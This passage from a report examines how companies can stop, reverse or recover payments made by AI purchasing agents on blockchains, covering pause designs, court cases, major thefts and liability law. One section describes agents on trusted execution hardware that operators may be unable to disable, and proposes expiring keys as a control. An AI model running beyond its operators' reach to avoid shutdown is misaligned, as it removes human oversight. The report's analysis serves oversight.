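Elem and Talmon treat B as a one-off cost, arguing that a three-hour pause doesn't do three times the damage of a one-hour pause. But for the borrower above, the damage does grow with the length of the pause. Elem and Talmon also describe these costs as tools for structured thinking that designers can't measure with much confidence, which seems right.

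**Partial pauses.** One option is to suspend only the dangerous functions. A lending service can stop new loans and the sale of collateral while still accepting repayments. The emergency council of the exchange Curve can stop the issue of new reward tokens, but it cannot block deposits or withdrawals. This limit protects users from the council, but it helps little if the flaw is in the withdrawal function. Open withdrawals can also start a run. If a thief takes $500,000 from a $10 million pool and everyone can still withdraw in full, those who withdraw the first $9.5 million lose nothing and the last depositors get nothing. Paying everyone 95 cents on the dollar until the loss is settled removes the reason to rush.

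**Pauses that expire.** A contract can store the time at which a pause ends, say 48 hours after it starts, and require a vote to extend it. Someone with a stolen key then can't lock up users' money for good, as they could with a simple on-off setting. If the team paused the contract because of a flaw, it has to repair the flaw or win the vote before the pause ends. Otherwise the contract reopens with the flaw still in it.

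Letting the power to pause a contract expire is risky. The exchange Balancer let its team pause some of its pools for a fixed period, after which nobody could. When an attack came in November 2025, that period had ended for the older pools, and the attacker drained them. The team was able to pause newer pools with the same kind of design. Elem and Talmon recommend ending the power only after specific security checks, such as a mathematical proof that the code is correct, and requiring councils to be reappointed regularly.

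A contract can also give one employee, or monitoring software, a key that can only pause it, and require several signatures to reopen it. A false alarm from the software would then cause a delay but couldn't move any money.

### Contracts that an agent leaves behind

None of this helps with a contract that has no stop function, and an agent that publishes contracts may well leave the function out. The company can shut down the agent and take down the website through which most people reach the contract, but people can still call the contract directly or put up a copy of the site.

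In *Setting Standards for Altering and Undoing Smart Contracts* (2016), written well before today's agents, Marino and Juels examined what a smart contract would need to support the ways contract law changes or ends an agreement. Termination ends the remaining duties, while rescission also puts the parties back where they were before the agreement. Modification and reformation change the terms. A pause is at most a temporary form of termination. To rescind a pyramid scheme, the contract would also have to hold enough money to repay the victims, but the organiser has usually taken it by then. Seneviratne objects that purely legal solutions may weaken decentralisation and users' trust.

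In their newer paper, Marino and Juels call for research into kill switches for contracts that agents deploy. They want to limit these controls to agents so that other blockchain users will accept them. That limit will be difficult to enforce across a whole ledger because, as they point out, an address doesn't show whether a person or an agent is behind it.

A company can require that every contract its own agents deploy can be paused. Its signer can refuse any deployment that doesn't go through a factory, a contract that creates new contracts from approved templates. Each template would include a pause function whose key belongs to employees, and a way for users to withdraw during a pause. The agent could then choose the settings but could not leave out the pause function. This depends on the signer as much as the spending limits do, because a thief or an agent with an unrestricted key could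 deploy contracts without the factory.

### Agents on hardware that nobody controls

Even stopping the model process is difficult if no single operator runs it. Marino and Juels describe a partnership between ElizaOS, a framework for building agents, and Oasis, a network whose computers have trusted execution environments. These are protected areas of a processor that hide a program's data even from the machine's owner, so no operator can extract the agent's key. If the network can restart the agent elsewhere, switching off one computer doesn't stop it.

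Marino and Juels say that there may be "no way in principle" to identify or disable such an agent. That is possible but not yet typical. Many agents rely on a model on a company's servers, and the company can refuse their requests. An agent also has to pay for computing time and network fees, so its owner can stop it by no longer refilling its wallet. Neither method would work on an agent that runs a freely available model on the same decentralised hardware and earns its own income.

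The people who set up an agent can put its money in a smart-contract account and give it a key that expires every 24 hours unless an employee renews it, rather than one that works until somebody revokes it. Once the key expires, the ledger's nodes block the agent from spending from the account, even if nobody can find where it is running. The expiry would not stop the agent from spending money it has earned or moved to other addresses.

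For the purchasing company, this means an employee must sign once a day, including weekends. A 72-hour key would avoid the weekend work, but a fault that began on Friday evening could then cost up to $65,000 under the refilling allowance before the key expired.

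## Recovering assets after a transaction is final

Revoking an agent's key protects the money still in the account, but a final payment stays with whoever received it. To get it back, the company needs help from people it doesn't control. The table lists the possible routes from easiest to hardest.

| Route | Who decides | How fast | What it can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund | The recipient | Minutes, or never | Whatever the recipient still has |
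| Block at an exchange | Each exchange | Once it has the address and believes the report | Assets that arrive there |
| Freeze by a stablecoin's issuer | The issuer | Within about a day in the largest case, then weeks to return the tokens | That issuer's tokens at known addresses |
| Emergency action on a layer 2 | The ledger's council, then often a vote | One to three days to freeze, about seven weeks to release | Assets still on that layer 2 |
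| Change to the ledger | Validators, or everyone who runs the ledger's software | Days to weeks | Assets still on that ledger |

After an honest mistake, the company should try these in order. After a theft, it should contact exchanges and the issuer before it writes to the recipient, because asking for the money back would warn the thief to move it.

### Asking the recipient

A regular supplier can return a duplicate payment within minutes. It should first verify the request using contact details it already has, since a fraudster could pose as the payer and ask for the refund to be sent to a different address.

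If the recipient is a stranger, the company can ask for the assets back by attaching a message to a tiny transaction. The recipient may never read it or may have already sold the assets, as the man who received Lobstar Wilde's tokens did almost immediately. If the agent made up the address and nobody has its key, the company has no one to contact.

### Alerting exchanges

An exchange can lock the account of a customer who deposits stolen assets, and it usually knows who that customer is. The company that lost the assets has to tell the exchange which addresses to look for. These are easy to find on the public ledger at first, but get harder to find as the thief splits up the assets.

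The biggest test of recovery so far followed the theft from Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, on 29 October 2026. The attackers were human, but Binance then had the same problem as a company whose AI agent has emptied its wallet. Hindustan Times' *North Korea behind $6.3 billion Binance crypto theft* quotes TRM Labs, a firm that traces ledger transactions, as saying that about $6.36 billion left Binance's wallets on ten ledgers, most of it in about 20 minutes. Binance suspected that the attackers had submitted withdrawals from an engineer's laptop, and found no sign that any private key had leaked. On Ethereum, the attackers used 50 authorisations, signed in advance, to attach their own code to a Binance wallet under EIP-7702. Qazinform's *New clues emerge in $6.3 billion Binance hack investigation* explains that this also let them take new deposits as they arrived.

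Two days later, the FBI blamed TraderTraitor, a North Korean group it also holds responsible for the Bybit theft. The FBI published a list of the attackers' addresses and asked exchanges and other services to block them. According to The Block's *North Korean hackers launder $242 million of Binance loot via Tron* (2026), the list had 608 Ethereum addresses but none on Tron, a ledger where the attackers had taken about $628 million. An analyst calculated that they laundered about $242 million there in the first two days, of which $194 million left Tron through bridges and swap services. InfoCity's *Binance получила постановление суда ADGM для содействия возврату активов* (2026) reports that by 18 November, Binance's lawyers were working from a constantly updated list of 26,000 addresses.

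Some services don't block anyone. THORChain, a network that swaps assets between ledgers, has no customer accounts and doesn't check identities. According to CryptoPotato's *Binance Hackers Have Moved $600M Through THORChain*, co-founder Chad Barraford argues that 98% of the network's trading is legitimate and that a shutdown would hurt many ordinary users but barely inconvenience criminals.

Yet THORChain did accidentally stop the attackers for a while. On 31 October, a reshuffle of Ethereum's newest blocks caused it to refund a deposit of 10 ETH twice, which triggered an emergency pause for all users. A day later, trading was still suspended on 10 of its 13 ledgers. So THORChain can halt trading to protect its own funds, and its refusal to do so for theft victims is a choice. Barraford could fairly reply that a short pause for repairs is very different from deciding who may trade, but THORChain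 also profits from the trades it lets through. TRM Labs estimated that it had earned at least $1 million from swaps linked to the theft.

By late November, the tracing firms Chainalysis and Elliptic estimated that over $600 million had passed through THORChain and another $342 million through a CoinJoin service, which combines several people's bitcoin in one transaction to hide where each coin came from. The two figures total $942 million, but Elliptic warned that some of the money may have gone through THORChain more than once.

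### Asking an issuer to freeze a stablecoin

The contract behind a freezable stablecoin keeps a list of blocked addresses and checks it before every transfer. The issuer adds an address by sending one transaction, and from then on the holder can't move the tokens. This takes seconds. Most of the delay comes from persuading the issuer that a theft occurred and that the address belongs to the thief.

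A freeze leaves the tokens at the thief's address, so the issuer must take another step to return them. Some contracts let the issuer move frozen tokens without the holder's signature. Tether's contract lets the company destroy the frozen tokens and issue new ones to the victim.

After the Binance theft, Tether, Circle, Ripple and World Liberty Financial froze about $2.67 billion in stablecoins. TRM Labs says the attackers rushed to get rid of their USDT, Tether's token, before Tether could block it. They exchanged about 325 million USDT for ether. They also deposited USDT as collateral with the lending service Aave and borrowed ether, which they can keep if they never repay the loan. Ether has no issuer that can freeze it. The deposited USDT is in Aave's contract with other customers' deposits, so Tether can't block that address without blocking all of them.

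On Tron, Tether froze 378.7 million USDT, about 60% of what the attackers had taken on that ledger. The attackers had moved nearly all of the rest within two days. Because they rushed, they lost about 12% of what they put through THORChain to fees and poor prices.

No issuer could freeze or recover the bitcoin and ether. On 30 October, TRM Labs counted more than 420,000 ETH and 18,270 BTC held by the attackers, together worth about $2.4 billion.

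### How much Binance got back

| What happened to the money | Amount | Share of the $6.36 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Issuers froze it as stablecoins | $2.67 billion | 42% |
| Arbitrum's emergency council seized it | About $30 million | 0.5% |
| The attackers held it as bitcoin or ether on 30 October | About $2.4 billion | 38% |
| Other tokens, and losses in conversion | About $1.3 billion | 20% |

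The last row is what remains after subtracting the others. Some of that money probably became ether later. CoinGape's *Binance Hacker Launders $136.8M in ETH via THORChain* (2026) reports that the attackers' main wallets held 602,402 ETH before they swapped 74,880 of it for bitcoin on 17 November. The earlier total is about 182,000 ETH more than TRM Labs had counted, a difference worth roughly $330 million at that day's price.

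Other published estimates of the total range from $6.3 billion to $6.43 billion, a spread that rounding and changing prices can easily explain. *Binance hit by record $6.3 billion crypto hack, scrambles to freeze funds* (Martin, 2026) counts 20 ledgers, while TRM Labs counts ten. The differences over frozen assets matter more. Binance gave a figure of about $3 billion the day after the theft, and CryptoPotato later gave $2.85 billion. TRM Labs' total of $2.7 billion covers only the four issuers and Arbitrum, so the higher figures probably include assets that exchanges and other firms had blocked.

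Most of the frozen money had still not been released in early December. Some firms wanted a formal legal process before they would release anything, so Binance went to the courts of Abu Dhabi Global Market, the financial centre where it is mainly regulated. On 18 November, 20 days after the theft, a judge there issued a worldwide freezing order for $6.5 billion against the unknown thieves and ordered them to hand over the assets. The judge also issued temporary orders against firms that had frozen some of the assets, without accusing those firms of wrongdoing. Basis Desk's *Binance Wins Abu Dhabi Court Order to Recover Frozen Hack Assets* (2026), an AI-written article, says there were 18 such firms.

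Binance recovered the first of its lost money in early December. BitGo, which issues World Liberty Financial's stablecoin USD1, moved $27.8 million in USD1 from an attacker's wallet to Binance, Jeong reports in *Binance claws back first slice of $6.3 billion it lost*. That is about 1% of the stablecoins that issuers had frozen, and 0.4% of the loss.

Binance replaced stolen assets with its own money, so its customers didn't have to wait for them to be recovered. Khaleej Times' *Binance replenishes 90% of assets stolen in record $6.3-billion hack* (2026) reported that the exchange had replaced 90% of the stolen assets by 31 October. It could afford to because the loss was only about 4.4% of its reserves, according to The Block's *Binance* (2026). The 90% figure doesn't measure how much Binance got back from the thieves.

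### Arbitrum's emergency council

A layer 2 often has a group of people who can change its contracts at short notice if something goes wrong. On Arbitrum, one of the largest layer 2 ledgers on Ethereum, this is the Security Council. It has twelve members, and the larger decisions belong to Arbitrum DAO, in which holders of the ARB token vote. (A DAO, or decentralised autonomous organisation, is a group that makes decisions through votes on a ledger.)

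Unlike an ordinary user, the council can move assets out of an address without its owner's signature. Messages from Ethereum reach Arbitrum through a contract called the Inbox. 品傳媒's *幣安提案Arbitrum DAO 取回遭凍結8,426枚ETH與ARB* (2026) describes how the council used this contract to seize assets after the Binance theft, although Arbitrum calls the seizure a freeze. The council temporarily upgraded the Inbox, used the new version to move the assets from the attackers' address to one that nobody can spend from, and then restored the original contract.

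**The Kelp theft.** Thieves took about $292 million from Kelp on 18 April 2026. Kelp accepts ether from customers and gives them a token, rsETH, that represents their deposit. The thieves exploited the rsETH bridge to release tokens, then used them as collateral to borrow ether on Aave. Three days later, nine of the twelve council members voted to seize the 30,766 ETH that was still on Arbitrum, worth about $71 million, or a quarter of the theft. Griff Green, one of the members, wrote of "countless hours of debates", according to Bitcoinist's *Arbitrum Acts Fast* (2026). Law enforcement had advised the council on who the thieves were.

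Returning the ether was harder than seizing it. On 25 April, Aave Labs, KelpDAO and colleagues (2026), in *[Constitutional] AIP*, asked the DAO to release it to a joint effort to restore the backing of rsETH. A preliminary vote went strongly in favour. On 1 May, a lawyer gave the DAO notice that it must not move the ether. The lawyer, Gerstein, in *[Constitutional] AIP*, explained that he represented people to whom a US court had awarded damages years earlier against North Korea, which had never paid. His clients argued that North Korean hackers had stolen the ether, so it counted as North Korean property and could be used to pay the debt.

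Another post in *[Constitutional] AIP* argued on behalf of the depositors that a thief doesn't own what he steals. Aave asked the court to cancel the notice and compared the creditors' theory to "finders keepers", according to Protos' *Aave dismisses restraining notice for rescued funds as 'finders keepers'*.

On 8 May, the court allowed a vote on sending the ether to a wallet controlled by Aave LLC, on condition that the company kept it there until the court decided otherwise. Aave Labs and colleagues told voters that the main question, whether and when the money could go to the recovery effort, was still open. The Defiant's *Court greenlights Arbitrum DAO vote to move USD71M in recovered Kelp ETH* adds that the court had not ruled on Aave's demand for a $300 million cash bond either. Three weeks after the theft, the victims still had no access to the recovered ether.

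The victims recovered their losses mostly by other means. A coalition called DeFi United pledged enough ether to restore the backing of rsETH, and Aave sold off the thieves' positions on 6 May. Protos' *Aave TVL still down 43% since KelpDAO hack* reports that the replacement collateral had arrived by late May and that Aave said all its markets were back to normal. As with Binance, the victims recovered quickly because companies had money to spare and a reason to protect their reputation.

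**The Binance theft.** The council acted faster in October. At 00:08 UTC on the 30th, the night after the theft, it moved 8,426 ETH and 74.6 million ARB. On 5 November, Binance asked the DAO to return them. Goverland, a site that tracks such votes, lists the stages for the similar Kelp proposal:

- a week of discussion
- a week for a preliminary vote
- 3 days' wait before the binding vote
- 14 days of voting, or 16 if enough votes arrive only at the end
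- 8 days' wait on Arbitrum
- at least a week to confirm the result on Ethereum
- 3 more days' wait there

These add up to at least 49 days. The wait gives users time to object or leave before a change takes effect, which is sensible for most changes but slow for a victim waiting to recover assets.

CoinLab's *Arbitrum DAO vote to give Binance 8,426 ETH, 74.6M ARB hits quorum* (2026) reports that votes in favour had reached 160.6 million ARB by 2 December, above the required 150 million. Voting was due to close on 4 December, so even if the proposal passed, the assets couldn't move before 22 December.

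A large victim can agree to terms that few companies that had lost $200,000 could accept. Coin Insider's *Arbitrum Vote Could Return Frozen Binance Hack Assets* describes a promise by Binance to pay, without limit, the legal costs and liabilities of the council's members, the Arbitrum Foundation and the developer Offchain Labs. Binance must also give up the assets if a court decides that they belong to somebody else.

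### Changing the ledger itself

Ethereum's users once changed the ledger to undo a theft. The DAO was an investment fund run by a smart contract. On 17 June 2016, a thief used a flaw in the contract to take about 3.6 million ETH, then worth around $50 million. The contract's rules stopped the thief from withdrawing the ether for several weeks, which gave users time to debate reversing the theft while the ether could still be recovered.

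Developers first proposed that the computers producing blocks should refuse the thief's transactions. They dropped this after researchers found that attackers could use the new check to overload the network. They then proposed a hard fork, a rule change that old software rejects. It made a single exception that moved the ether from The DAO and its offshoots to a contract from which investors could withdraw their share. In an informal vote weighted by ether, about 87% supported the fork, although the holders of most ether didn't vote.

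The fork took effect on 20 July 2016. It didn't erase any transactions, though people often call it a rollback. The theft is still on the ledger, followed by a transfer that nobody signed. Some users rejected the exception and kept running the old software. Their ledger continues as Ethereum Classic, where the thief kept the ether. Everyone who had held ether before the fork now had coins on both ledgers.

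Ethereum hasn't repeated this. In November 2017, somebody accidentally disabled a contract on which many Parity wallets depended, locking about 514,000 ETH. The owners asked for a change to the ledger to release the ether but didn't get one. After the Bybit theft in 2025, some people called for another rollback, but developers rejected the idea. Much more now depends on Ethereum's transaction history than in 2016. Stolen ether soon passes through exchanges, lending contracts and layer 2 ledgers, so reversing the theft would also undo or distort many honest people's trades.

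A smaller group of validators can act much more quickly. On 22 May 2025, a thief exploited an arithmetic error to take about $220 million from Cetus on the Sui ledger. He moved roughly $60 million to Ethereum before Sui's validators began ignoring transactions from his addresses, which trapped $162 million that same day. A transaction on Sui needs the support of validators holding two-thirds of the stake, so a group holding a little over a third can block it.

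Blocking the thief did not return the money, because moving it still required his signature. The validators therefore voted on an upgrade that would allow specific transactions from his addresses without it. Within a week, validators with about 91% of the stake had voted yes. The upgrade moved the money to a multisignature wallet, with Cetus, the Sui Foundation and the security firm OtterSec as keyholders. Cetus reopened in June, using the recovered assets, its own reserves and a loan from the foundation.

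This is a far better result than Binance or Kelp achieved, in large part because the money stayed on one ledger whose validators agreed. Those validators had no control over the $60 million on Ethereum.

### The dispute over override powers

Defenders of these powers first cite the harm to victims. Green justified the April seizure with the saying that evil triumphs when good people do nothing. Defenders can also argue that leaving stolen money alone can leave it in the hands of the North Korean government. TRM Labs attributes about 85% of the value stolen in cryptocurrency hacks in 2026 to North Korean hackers, and US agencies say the government uses this money to support the regime. Arbitrum also said that it had taken care not to affect other users or applications.

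Critics have three main objections. The first is censorship, since people who can block a thief can also block a dissident if a government tells them to. The second is capture, since anyone who obtains nine of the council's keys by theft, purchase or threats could take other users' assets on Arbitrum. *Arbitrum's $30M Recovery Exposes Centralization Risks* (Brooks, 2026) raises this question of who controls upgrades. The third is unequal treatment, because the people with the power help some victims and not others.

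The evidence for unequal treatment is the strongest. Investors in The DAO got their ether back and the owners of the Parity wallets did not, although neither group was to blame for its loss. Issuers froze $2.67 billion for Binance within about a day, but the USDC stolen from Drift Protocol in April moved between ledgers for hours. Better evidence or clearer instructions from the police could justify such differences, but Binance's size probably made a difference too.

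Arbitrum's council has not been captured so far, though it could be. The Kelp case gives the censorship argument some support. The creditors' notice arrived ten days after the seizure, and it could only matter because somebody now controlled the ether. L2BEAT's governance team, in *[Constitutional] AIP*, voted for the transfer and denied that this set a precedent, arguing that the court hadn't compelled the DAO to act. That argument is unconvincing because the court had restrained the ether and, according to the proposal itself, the order "forces a modification" of the plan. The ether was originally to go to a wallet with keyholders from four organisations, but the version put to the vote named a single company as the recipient.

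Almost everyone on both sides agrees that the thieves should not keep the money. The council could already upgrade Arbitrum's contracts before it used that power to seize money from a thief.

Defenders and critics disagree about whether people can keep such a power to seize assets limited to clear thefts for decades, under pressure from courts, governments and large customers. Two seizures in just over six months are too few to show how institutions will behave. They also disagree about what a ledger is for. Defenders tend to see it as a service whose operators should protect customers when they can. Critics value it because it applies the same rules to everyone, and they think an exception for a sympathetic victim damages that for all the other users. More data won't settle this second disagreement, but users can choose between Bitcoin, which has no council, and Arbitrum, whose council might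 recover their assets.

Even people who disagree on this could support a higher standard for handing assets over than for freezing them. A council can lift a mistaken freeze, though the owner loses some time. If it gives the assets to the wrong claimant, who then spends them, it repeats the kind of irreversible mistake it was trying to correct. Arbitrum's process follows this pattern, since the council decides quickly on a freeze and voters decide slowly on a handover. The two powers aren't fully separate, because a council that can upgrade the contracts could in principle move the assets again without a vote.

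One delegate in the Kelp vote asked for a standing policy on seized assets. If such a policy set out in advance the evidence the council needs, the minimum loss and the appeal process, it would address part of the complaint about unequal treatment. Companies could also use it to check whether their own losses could ever qualify.

### What a company can expect after an agent's mistake

The purchasing company's chance of recovery depends on the asset, the ledger, the speed of the response and the size of the loss. The company chooses the first two in advance, for example a freezable stablecoin instead of ether, or a layer 2 with an active council.

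Speed is difficult because thieves plan for it. The Binance attackers had begun their preparations at least 36 hours earlier. A thief can also exchange $25,000 in stablecoins for ether far more easily than Binance's attackers could exchange billions. The company should keep a list of contacts at the issuer and the main exchanges, along with a prepared report that needs only the transaction and the addresses. (Tokens with a dispute window would allow more time.)

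The size of a loss also affects whether it is worth recovering. If an employee who costs $30 an hour needs two hours to collect the evidence and write to an issuer, each request costs the company $60.

- **A $50 payment.** The request costs $60, so it loses money even if it always succeeds.
- **A $25,000 theft, the most the daily cap allows.** The request is worth making if it has more than about a 0.24% chance of success.
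- **A $200,000 theft, if the frozen tokens can be released only through a court case.** If the case costs $50,000, the company needs a better than 25% chance of winning the money back.

For a loss of $25,000, the same court case would cost twice the amount lost. An emergency council is even less likely to help. Its members spent hours debating what to do about $71 million, and nothing suggests that they would upgrade a ledger's contracts over a duplicate order. Somebody intervened in only about a fifth of the incidents in which Elem and Talmon thought intervention was possible.

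An agent's mistake is also harder to explain to the issuer than a theft, because the payment looks normal and has a valid signature, and the recipient may honestly believe the money is his. Freezing every payment a customer regretted would invite false claims. The company's best evidence is its own records, such as an order for $30 next to a payment of $3,000.

In the earlier comparison, acting with an undo was better than waiting only if the undo worked at least about 82% of the time. Tether caught about 60% of the money taken on Tron, Sui's validators saved 74% of the Cetus money, and Arbitrum's council secured 24% of what Kelp lost. These figures are shares of a loss, so they aren't directly comparable to the 82% success rate. But they come from some of the most determined rescues so far, and smaller victims should expect to recover less. Recovery is worth attempting after a large loss,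 but the possibility of it doesn't justify a higher spending cap or a shorter hold.

The same powers can hurt the company. If its agent accepts stolen tokens as payment, an issuer may freeze the company's address along with the thief's. An agent that receives money should therefore check each payer against current lists of blocked addresses and receive payments in a separate wallet, so that a freeze on that wallet doesn't stop its purchases.

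## Who is legally responsible and what the law requires

A court can sometimes force a recipient to return a payment without altering the original ledger entry. It can order him to sign a new transfer or pay the same value in ordinary money, and if he refuses, it can seize his other property. The company therefore has to know who the recipient is and find a court with power over him, and he must still own something worth taking.

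The company recovers its money only if all these conditions hold, so their probabilities multiply. Suppose the purchasing agent mistakenly sends $3,000 to a stranger. If the company has a 40% chance of identifying him, then a 50% chance of finding a court with jurisdiction over him, and then a 50% chance that he still has the money, its claim is worth 10% of $3,000, or $300, before legal costs. If the money went instead to a regular supplier whose contract names a court, the chance might be 95% at each step, and the claim would be worth about $2,570.

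The company also needs a legal ground for repayment. After a duplicate payment, it can usually claim unjust enrichment, because the supplier has gained at the company's expense and has no right to keep the money. In many countries, a recipient who honestly spent the money has a defence. A valid contract normally blocks such a claim, so it is much harder to recover the money if the agent agreed to an absurd price.

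### Quoine v B2C2

In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal considered trades that programs had made at absurd prices. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded there with its own software.

1. On 13 April 2017, Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update the program that placed most of the exchange's own orders. The program could no longer read outside prices and stopped trading bitcoin against ether.
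2. Over the next six days, the remaining orders ran down until few were left.
3. On 19 April, the exchange's software concluded that two customers who had borrowed ether might be unable to repay it. It automatically bought ether for them at the best price on offer, without asking them.
4. B2C2's program had also run out of prices to work from. It fell back on a preset price of 10 bitcoin for one ether, about 250 times the market rate of 0.04.
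5. The programs made 13 trades, which the exchange settled automatically. B2C2 received about 3,092.5 bitcoin for ether worth about 12.4.

Quoine noticed the next day and reversed the trades. It could do so because the balances were entries in its own accounts, not on a public ledger. But the court held that the reversal breached the contract. Quoine's terms described a filled order as "irreversible". A risk statement on its website said that it might cancel trades at an "aberrant value", but that statement was not part of the contract.

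Quoine had the technical power to cancel trades but, unlike the US exchanges after the flash crash of 2010, no rule that allowed it. An operator that wants to correct its customers' mistakes therefore has to reserve the right to do so before they happen.

A party that wins in court may receive compensation instead of the original assets. In B2C2's case against Quoine, the first judge refused to order Quoine to return the bitcoin because the price had risen so far that this would have caused Quoine substantial hardship. He left the amount of damages for a later hearing.

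### How the court judged the mistake

Quoine argued that the trades were invalid because the two customers had made a mistake. In Singapore, a contract is void if one side was mistaken about a term and the other side actually knew about the mistake. Under equity, a more flexible body of law, a court can also cancel a contract if the other side should have known about the mistake and behaved unconscionably.

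Four of the five judges found no mistake about a term. Both programs had worked as their designers intended and had produced the contract price. The customers had wrongly assumed that the exchange would keep working properly, which is a mistake about the circumstances of the contract rather than its terms.

The four judges also considered what B2C2 would have had to know if the mistake had mattered legally. Since a program has no knowledge in the legal sense, they asked whether its programmer knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken buyer would ever accept the price, and whether he was trying to take advantage of that. They also considered anything he learned after writing the program but before the trade, so a trader who discovers a fault and lets the program keep running can't rely on having written it innocently.

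B2C2's programmer, Maxime Boonen, had added the fallback price mainly to keep the program running and to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. He thought trades at that price were unlikely, and he learned of the fault only after the trades happened. The majority therefore found that he had not known of the mistake or tried to exploit it.

Jonathan Mance, the fifth judge, would have let Quoine cancel the trades. The morning after the trades, Boonen had emailed Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". The majority treated the email as evidence only of what he thought afterwards, but Mance thought it showed that any reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have recognised a fundamental error. He wrote that computers are "outworkers, not overlords". Cancelling the trades would have cost B2C2 only a windfall, and nobody else had acquired any rights in the bitcoin.

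The majority's rule is more predictable, and it encourages companies to agree in advance how to handle errors. Mance's rule gives a fairer result here, but courts would have to decide when a price is absurd. It also works best while the first recipient still holds the assets, and on a public ledger they may reach an innocent buyer within minutes.

### Applying the judgment to AI agents

The majority in the Singapore Court of Appeal relied on the fact that B2C2's program was deterministic, meaning that the same input always led to the same output. The court said the program could not "develop its own responses to varying conditions", which an AI agent can do. Removing the randomness from a language model would make it deterministic in a narrow sense, but nobody would have chosen its responses in advance, so the court's reasoning still wouldn't apply.

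It is also unclear who counts as the programmer. One firm trained the model, another may have built the agent's software, and the purchasing company wrote a few lines of instructions. Probably none of them thought about the price of a particular dataset. If all that mattered was whether a programmer had planned to exploit mistakes, the user of an AI agent could keep almost any windfall. The first judge expected the law to develop for computers that could be said to have minds of their own. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* discusses this question for AI systems that work without a human in the loop.

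Part of the judgment readily applies to AI agents. If the company's employees see that a seller has left two zeros off its prices and let the agent keep buying, their knowledge counts. Many agents also record their reasoning. An entry such as "this price must be an error, so buy now" would be strong evidence that the agent had identified the mistake, but the judgment doesn't settle whether its owner would be treated as knowing too. Mance's test avoids this difficulty because it depends on what a reasonable trader would have concluded from the circumstances. It suits AI agents better, but it comes from a dissent, and courts in other countries don't have to follow either view.

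Suppose a seller accidentally lists a $30 dataset at $3,000, and a company's purchasing agent accepts. On the majority's reasoning, the company is probably bound, because $3,000 was the agreed price and the seller didn't set out to exploit anyone. If the dataset is listed at $30 and the agent offers $3,000, the company has a better case, since the seller's own listing shows that the offer was a mistake.

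### Who bears the loss

An AI agent can't pay damages, because it isn't a legal person and owns nothing. The *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (2024), which the UN's trade law commission (UNCITRAL) wrote for countries to adopt, attributes an agent's actions to somebody who can pay. According to the UN Information Service (2024), the model law covers AI, smart contracts and deals between machines.

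Under Article 7, the parties to a contract can agree on a procedure for attributing an automated system's actions. Otherwise, the actions are attributed to the person who uses the system to carry them out. UNCITRAL adds that an unexpected outcome is not enough on its own to avoid attribution, so the purchasing company can't escape a contract just by showing that nobody expected the agent to make it.

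Article 8 provides some relief when an agent acts unexpectedly. Broadly, the other party can't rely on an action if the agent's user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user didn't expect it. This is closer to Mance's approach than to the majority's, because it doesn't require anyone to have planned to exploit the mistake. However, the model law has legal force only in countries that enact it.

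Existing US law protects people who deal with a machine more than it protects the machine's owner. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every state has adopted, a person who makes an error while dealing with an automated system can sometimes cancel the transaction if the system gave no chance to correct it. The person has to report the error promptly and must not have benefited from what they received. This rule might protect a customer who mistypes an order to a company's agent, but it would not protect the company if its own agent made the error.

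Trading platforms use their terms to put the risk on the customer. Finder's August 2026 comparison, carried by Boston 25 News, summarises the disclosures of five of them.

| Platform | What the customer is responsible for |
|---|---|
| Robinhood | All risk from the agent's trades; Robinhood does not supervise or audit the agent |
| Public | Judging whether a strategy is suitable and checking the instructions before activation |
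| SoFi, through Composer | The final decision on every trade, and any departure from the strategy's rules |
| Coinbase for Agents | The customer's own trading activity, including decisions based on inaccurate output |
| Webull | Checking orders and monitoring positions; Webull accepts no liability for losses from AI-directed decisions |

Coinbase also has a separate adviser product, which is a fiduciary. It must act in the customer's interest, and it needs the customer's approval before it acts. Its disclosures still make the customer responsible for trading, but a court or regulator can refuse to enforce a term or find that a platform broke its own promises. Robinhood's support staff can compare the customer's instruction with what the agent did, which could help a customer show where the error occurred.

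In the US, the Securities Investor Protection Corporation covers up to $500,000 per customer, including up to $250,000 for cash, when a brokerage firm fails and assets are missing. It doesn't pay when an AI agent at a solvent firm buys the wrong share.

The purchasing company can negotiate better terms with a custodian, including a written payment limit, which can cap the company's losses and shift some of them to the custodian. If the contract requires the custodian to refuse any payment above $500, signing one for $5,000 is a breach, and the company can claim its loss unless the contract excludes liability. The company still bears the loss from a wrong payment of $400.

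Claims against the developer of the AI model are uncertain. The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. But it compensates only individuals, for injury, damaged property and lost data, so it would not cover a business whose agent sent money to the wrong address. That business would normally have to rely on its contract with the developer or prove negligence.

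### US consumers' rights to correct a payment

The Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 lets US consumers report an error up to 60 days after the bank sends the statement that shows it, a right that ledger users generally lack. The bank normally has ten business days to investigate, or 45 days if it provisionally returns the money. A consumer who promptly reports a stolen card or password is usually liable for no more than $50 of unauthorised transfers.

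These rights would help less with an agent's own mistakes than with theft. A bank that correctly carries out an instruction to pay $3,000 has made no error, even if the consumer meant $30. The law treats a transfer as authorised if the consumer gave somebody access to the account and hasn't told the bank that this access has ended. The law doesn't specify how this rule applies to an AI agent. If an attacker manipulates the agent, the consumer can argue that the attacker started the transfer without permission, but the bank can reply that the consumer gave the agent access.

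Whether the act covers stablecoins is unsettled. The act applies to "funds" in a consumer's account at a financial institution. In *Nero v. Uphold HQ* (2022), a federal court in New York let customers of a cryptocurrency platform pursue a claim under the act. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed in January 2025 to interpret "funds" as including stablecoins, but withdrew the proposal that May.

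A consumer whose stablecoins are held by a platform can therefore argue that the act entitles them to a refund, but the right isn't clear. A consumer who holds the private key has no institution to ask for one. The act wouldn't help the purchasing company in either case, because it protects only accounts used mainly for personal, family or household purposes.

### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

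Article 14 of the EU AI Act is the most detailed legal rule on human control of AI systems, but it applies only to systems the act classes as high-risk. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, notice problems and resist the tendency to trust it too much. They must also be able to "disregard, override or reverse the output" and to halt the system "in a safe state".

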